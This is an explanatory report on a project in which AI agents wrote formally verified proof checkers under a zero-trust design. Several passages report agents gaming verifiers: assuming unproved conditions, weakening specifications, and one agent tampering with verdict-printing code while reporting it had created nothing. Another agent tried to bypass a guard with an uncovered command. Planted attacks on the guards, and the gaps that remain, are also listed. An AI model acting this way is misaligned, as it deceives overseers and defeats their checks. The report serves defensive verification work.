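A project by Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, uncovered many of the solver faults described in the previous section. He had AI agents write proof checkers and prove them correct. A person only decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, and no person read the code or proofs. Philipp assumed that any agent might make mistakes or cheat to get a passing verdict. Developers who receive a monitor from an untrusted model are in much the same position, so this project is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the problem in practice.

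The agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote checkers for three kinds of solver. SAT solvers look for a way to set switches that meets a list of conditions. SMT solvers, such as z3, do the same for conditions that also involve arithmetic and other kinds of data. Answer-set solvers look for a consistent set of conclusions from a list of rules, or for the best such set.

### How the project worked

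Philipp borrowed the principle of "zero trust" from network security, where no component gets trust just because of where it sits. The work on each checker went roughly like this:

1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle and prove that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's answer is right. Isabelle then generates a working program, called the reference checker.
2. A person reviews whether the specification says what it should, and other agents search for counterexamples. The project then freezes the specification. A guard program refuses later changes by the agents who build on it, though they can report a problem with evidence.
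3. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust. They prove it correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, using a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
4. Every tool comes with a list of what remains trusted, including each unproved assumption and each parser. A scanning program compares the list with the code and reports any difference.
5. A separate agent rebuilds the work from a clean state and reruns every check. The first agent's own report counts for nothing.

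The Rust checkers are useful because they are fast: on the largest answer-set proof, the Rust version was 30 to 45 times faster than the reference checker. When developers run both checkers, a false certificate also has to pass two programs that rely on different compilers and proof tools. But the agents that wrote the Rust checkers had read the Isabelle theories, so the two versions could share a misunderstanding. Nobody has proved that the copied specifications match the originals, so Philipp relies on review and on comparing the two checkers' verdicts.

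The design had a circular dependency. Verus accepts a Rust program when z3 reports that certain formulas have no solution, so the proofs about the Rust checkers relied on one of the project's untrusted solvers. Philipp's agents therefore modified z3 to produce a certificate for each of these answers, and ran the certificates through the checkers. A faulty Rust checker might approve the evidence for its own correctness, but that evidence also had to pass a checker generated by Isabelle, whose correctness proof uses neither Verus nor z3. Another program validated the last step in Verus's translation of Rust into formulas, but the earlier steps still have to be trusted.

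### What the agents produced

Verus sent 3,726 queries to z3 while verifying the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs, and the project certified every answer. Two SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16 involved fixed-length binary numbers and went to a separate Isabelle checker. Certification took about 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 for Verus, so it roughly doubled the total time.

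For answer-set problems, the agents ran a solver 16,015 times with many different settings. The solver produced no proof in 322 runs because the certificate format didn't cover their settings, and another 31 runs gave no valid proof. These 353 runs are failures of completeness rather than soundness. Both checkers accepted the proofs from the other 15,662 runs.

The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, about 132,000 in total. The specifications and their copies, which a person had to review, came to 5,084 lines, about 4% of that. This greatly reduces the amount to review, although an expert still needs a long time to read 5,000 lines of formal definitions carefully. The flow example would need far less review because its specification fits in one sentence.

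However, the person didn't review the whole trusted base, which also included up to 8,500 lines of code for reading input and printing verdicts, plus 1,357 lines of tools for enforcing the project's rules. Agents wrote this code too, and no person read it. Philipp relied instead on second implementations, comparison tests and deliberately planted errors. Developers who seriously suspect the code's author should have somebody else write this code or at least read it, because a fault there can undermine a valid proof.

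### Faults that the agents' own checks missed

The specification that failed four of its six reviews describes the language into which Verus translates programs. The last failure was the mismatch between two text readers described in the previous section. Earlier reviewers had found false statements that were effectively axioms in the specification, and cases where it mixed up one name with another.

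The parser for queries about fixed-length and floating-point numbers was another weak point, with no second implementation. When a reviewer planted 18 errors in it, the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have led the checker to approve a false answer. One of these confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which caught all 18 errors.

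One agent wrote a comparison that always passed because it had the wrong file names and compared no files. The agent noticed and reported the error itself. Philipp says he can't tell from his data which errors were honest mistakes and which were attempts to game the checks. Developers usually can't tell from an untrusted model's passing test report either, so they should rerun the tests and check whether they could have failed.

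### Planting defects on purpose

Philipp also wanted to know what would happen if somebody built a faulty tool to get past the project's checks. He first asked AI agents to attack the project on their own, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. One had already altered the trusted code that prints verdicts, but its final report said it had created nothing. An agent then wrote a fixed list of known attacks, and the project ran each one through its real checks.

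| Target of the attack | Defects planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified SAT checker, given false proofs | 5 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Validator for Verus's translation | 39 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Protection of frozen specifications | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Scan for unproved assumptions | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the quality of tests | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Trusted code that prints verdicts | 3 | 3 | 0 |

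Five false proofs are a small sample, but in a separate test the two SAT checkers also rejected about 3,200 bad proofs. More importantly, the soundness theorem covers every possible proof, so the attacks mainly tested whether the theorem applied to the running program.

The ordinary tools did much worse, initially accepting 14 of the 17 defects aimed at them. Philipp counts six gaps in these tools and the project's rules. One was that no rule required anybody to run the translation validator, which the agent coordinating the work found by searching for every place that called it.

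| Gap | Repair | What the repair can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The guard on frozen specifications watched editing tools but not other commands that change files | It now examines those commands too | Commands that it doesn't recognise |
| The scan for unproved assumptions skipped some types of file that the compiler included | It now follows those files | Code generated while the program is being built |
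| The same scan read one line at a time and missed an assumption spread over two | It now reads whole files | Assumptions hidden in abbreviations that the compiler expands |
| No tool noticed tests that could never fail | A new tool flags seven kinds of empty test | Tests that run but never reach the faulty code |
| The translation validator ran only because the agents' instructions said so | The project refuses changes to a checker without a full validation report | An agent that disables this rule |
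| The code that prints verdicts could report a rejected proof as verified | The project freezes every file containing such code | An agent that changes both a file and the record of its approved contents |

Any of these gaps could have made a sound checker useless. For example, an agent that can edit the specification can weaken the theorem until a bad checker satisfies it, and Verus will then correctly accept the proof.

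The zeros after the repairs are only mildly reassuring, because Philipp's team designed the repairs for these attacks. The first repair to the verdict-printing code stopped the known attack, but an outside reviewer then found two variants that got through. No amount of work on these tools would catch the backdoor that the specification permits.

A more basic weakness is that all the guards run under the agents' own account on the computer. An agent that finds an unguarded way to change a protected file could change the guard's records as well. Even an agent that isn't malicious may try to get around a guard. When a guard blocked a deletion during cleanup after the attacks, the agent coordinating the work tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover. A separate permission system stopped it. Philipp leaves stronger isolation to future work, but developers with a real monitor to protect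 shouldn't wait for it. They can keep the specifications, the checking tools and the approved file records on a machine that the untrusted model can't write to.

### How far the results generalise

Philipp ran everything on one laptop, often alongside other work, so the timings are rough. The 17 example programs weren't independent tests of the method, because nine came from his earlier tutorial and an agent had written the other eight to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. Certifying every query from these programs shows that the format covers the code it was designed for, but other people's programs may well need things it lacks.

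All the agents belonged to one model family. The reviewers did not see the conversations of the agents whose work they reviewed, but they could still share those agents' blind spots, as Knight and Leveson found with human programmers. The two proof systems limit this problem for the checkers' proofs. For specifications and parsers, where reviewers must rely on judgement, Philipp suggests using a second model family.

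Verus also has at least three known faults in the trusted part of its translation, and each lets it accept a false claim about a program. Philipp's system would certify the resulting query, because the query really has no solution. The three Rust checkers don't use the constructs that trigger these faults, but a hostile author could use those constructs in a monitor, so developers who rely on Verus should reject programs that contain them.

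Philipp's agents also had a specification that was easier to meet than the ones for many monitors would be, because "this formula has no solution" is a precise mathematical statement, unlike "this agent is trying to leak data."

### Models that gamed the verifier

Philipp had good reason to expect cheating, because it had happened in earlier projects. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had a Llama model translate verified programs from the language Dafny into Rust with Verus proofs, learning from its own successful translations. When the researchers switched off their filters, the model discovered a debugging instruction that tells the verifier to assume a contradiction, after which any program passes. The model used the trick in one program at first, then learned from that example and soon used it everywhere. When the researchers banned the instruction, the model found other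 tricks, including trivial specifications.

Aggarwal and colleagues responded with three filters. The first searches for forbidden instructions, and the second compares the translation with the original program. The third uses a model to try to satisfy the specification with something trivial, such as an empty list, much like the earlier test of whether a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy a specification.

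*AutoVerus* (2024) used a stricter rule for a narrower task, in which the model only had to add a proof to existing code. A separate tool removed the proof from the model's output and checked that the program and its specification hadn't changed. According to Philipp, the tool rejected 12% of the candidates as unsafe. This kind of check takes little compute and doesn't require judging the model's motives, so developers should use it whenever the code and specification are fixed.

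A verifier can't help if the specification was weak from the start. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes models that earned full reward from a verifier without writing the intended algorithm. Some specifications were too loose, and some tasks came with a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it. The verifier was correct to accept these programs, because they did meet their specifications.

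Searching the text of a proof is also less reliable than using the proof assistant to list what the proof depends on. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found Lean proofs that compiled and passed the usual text search for missing steps, but still relied on Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. In their largest runs on one set of competition problems, an audit of each proof's axioms removed 8 supposed successes from one method and 19 from another. Two of the gaps in Philipp's project arose in a similar way, because his scanning program also searched for suspicious text.

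### Two verified cryptography projects

Philipp had seen an agent cheat in his earlier work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The agents used GPT-5.5 at first and Claude Opus 4.8 later. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions, covering encryption, secure connections and a messaging program. For most of the software, the proofs only ruled out run-time errors, such as reading outside a list, and didn't show that the software computed the right result.

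An agent that couldn't prove some of the conditions told the verifier to assume them, then reported success. A person caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agents' instructions. The agents then began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban exemptions completely, because some code, such as code for network access, legitimately needs them. In the November project, he moved such rules out of the instructions and into programs that enforce them. This was a clear improvement, even though the enforcement had gaps.

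Some code in the July project had defects even though its proofs were valid. In an implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, a routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Published test examples for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In a program for secure remote logins, an agent swapped two inputs when deriving the encryption keys. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. No specification covered the order of the inputs, so the verifier could not detect the swap. Developers can similarly test a monitor by comparing it with VeriMon or another tool that the untrusted model did not help write.

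FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer to write and verify something similar. That is a factor of about 40, or 20 after counting review and the preparation of the agents' instructions. The evidence for these savings is thin because it comes from a single comparison.

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) applied AI-written proofs to SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They translated about 16,700 lines of Rust into Lean and proved that the code follows published standards and never crashes. The Lean development has 237,000 lines, including about 125,000 lines of proofs written by agents. The core specifications take up only 2,827 lines, which people reviewed against the text of the standards and tested on official examples.

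While writing proofs, the agents needed a person's approval to edit the specifications, axioms or code. This was sensible, because Ho and colleagues report that models still try to cheat by making unsound assumptions or weakening the goal. The proof work also uncovered real bugs. One hash function could return some wrong bytes when its output was requested in several pieces. An agent couldn't complete the proof for that case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a repair. SymCrypt's developers had independently found the same bug by comparing implementations.

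SymCrypt is stronger evidence than Philipp's examples that the method works on real software, since the verified code includes code Microsoft has already deployed. But its guarantee requires trusting more software in one respect, because some proofs use Lean commands that rely on compiled code. SymCrypt's specifications were much easier to review because there were published standards. Nobody has published a comparable standard for detecting a data leak, so a monitor's developers would have to write and justify their own.

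### How often do agents succeed?

AI-written verification has improved quickly. In late 2024, AlphaVerus solved 33% of a set of small verified programming tasks, with up to 256 attempts per task. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, requires proofs about Rust solutions to programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5, the best model in the original tests, proved about 14% on the first attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

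The two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at a Verus proof, while Opus 5.5 worked in Lean and could test drafts and submit up to 40 versions. Still, Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and it failed on only one. So most of the improvement probably came from the model and its ability to revise, not the switch to Lean.

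Smaller models can now do much of this work too. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten theorems in a sample at every setting except the lowest, while the older Haiku 4.5 proved none. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with only 8 billion parameters that proved 62.0% of 427 tasks in Lean. Developers who distrust their strongest model may therefore be able to have a weaker, more trusted model write both a simple monitor and its proof, and use the strongest model only for problems the weaker one can't solve.

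Larger systems are still harder for agents to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 whole software projects, in which the proof of one part can depend on many others. The best agent in August completed 27 of them but couldn't prove any specifications in the hardest projects. Agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of first proving general facts that they could reuse. A complete monitoring system, with its logging, storage and alerts, may be more like one of these projects than a contest problem, although newer models may already do better.

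As models get better at proofs, mistakes in specifications account for more of the remaining failures. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports results from three AI agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks with a complete success rate of under 1% in the original tests. The agents completed up to 96.2% of the tasks that had sound specifications. But the agents and researchers also found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, which people had written. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. They didn't have to trust the agents, because each finding came with an argument that a person could check.
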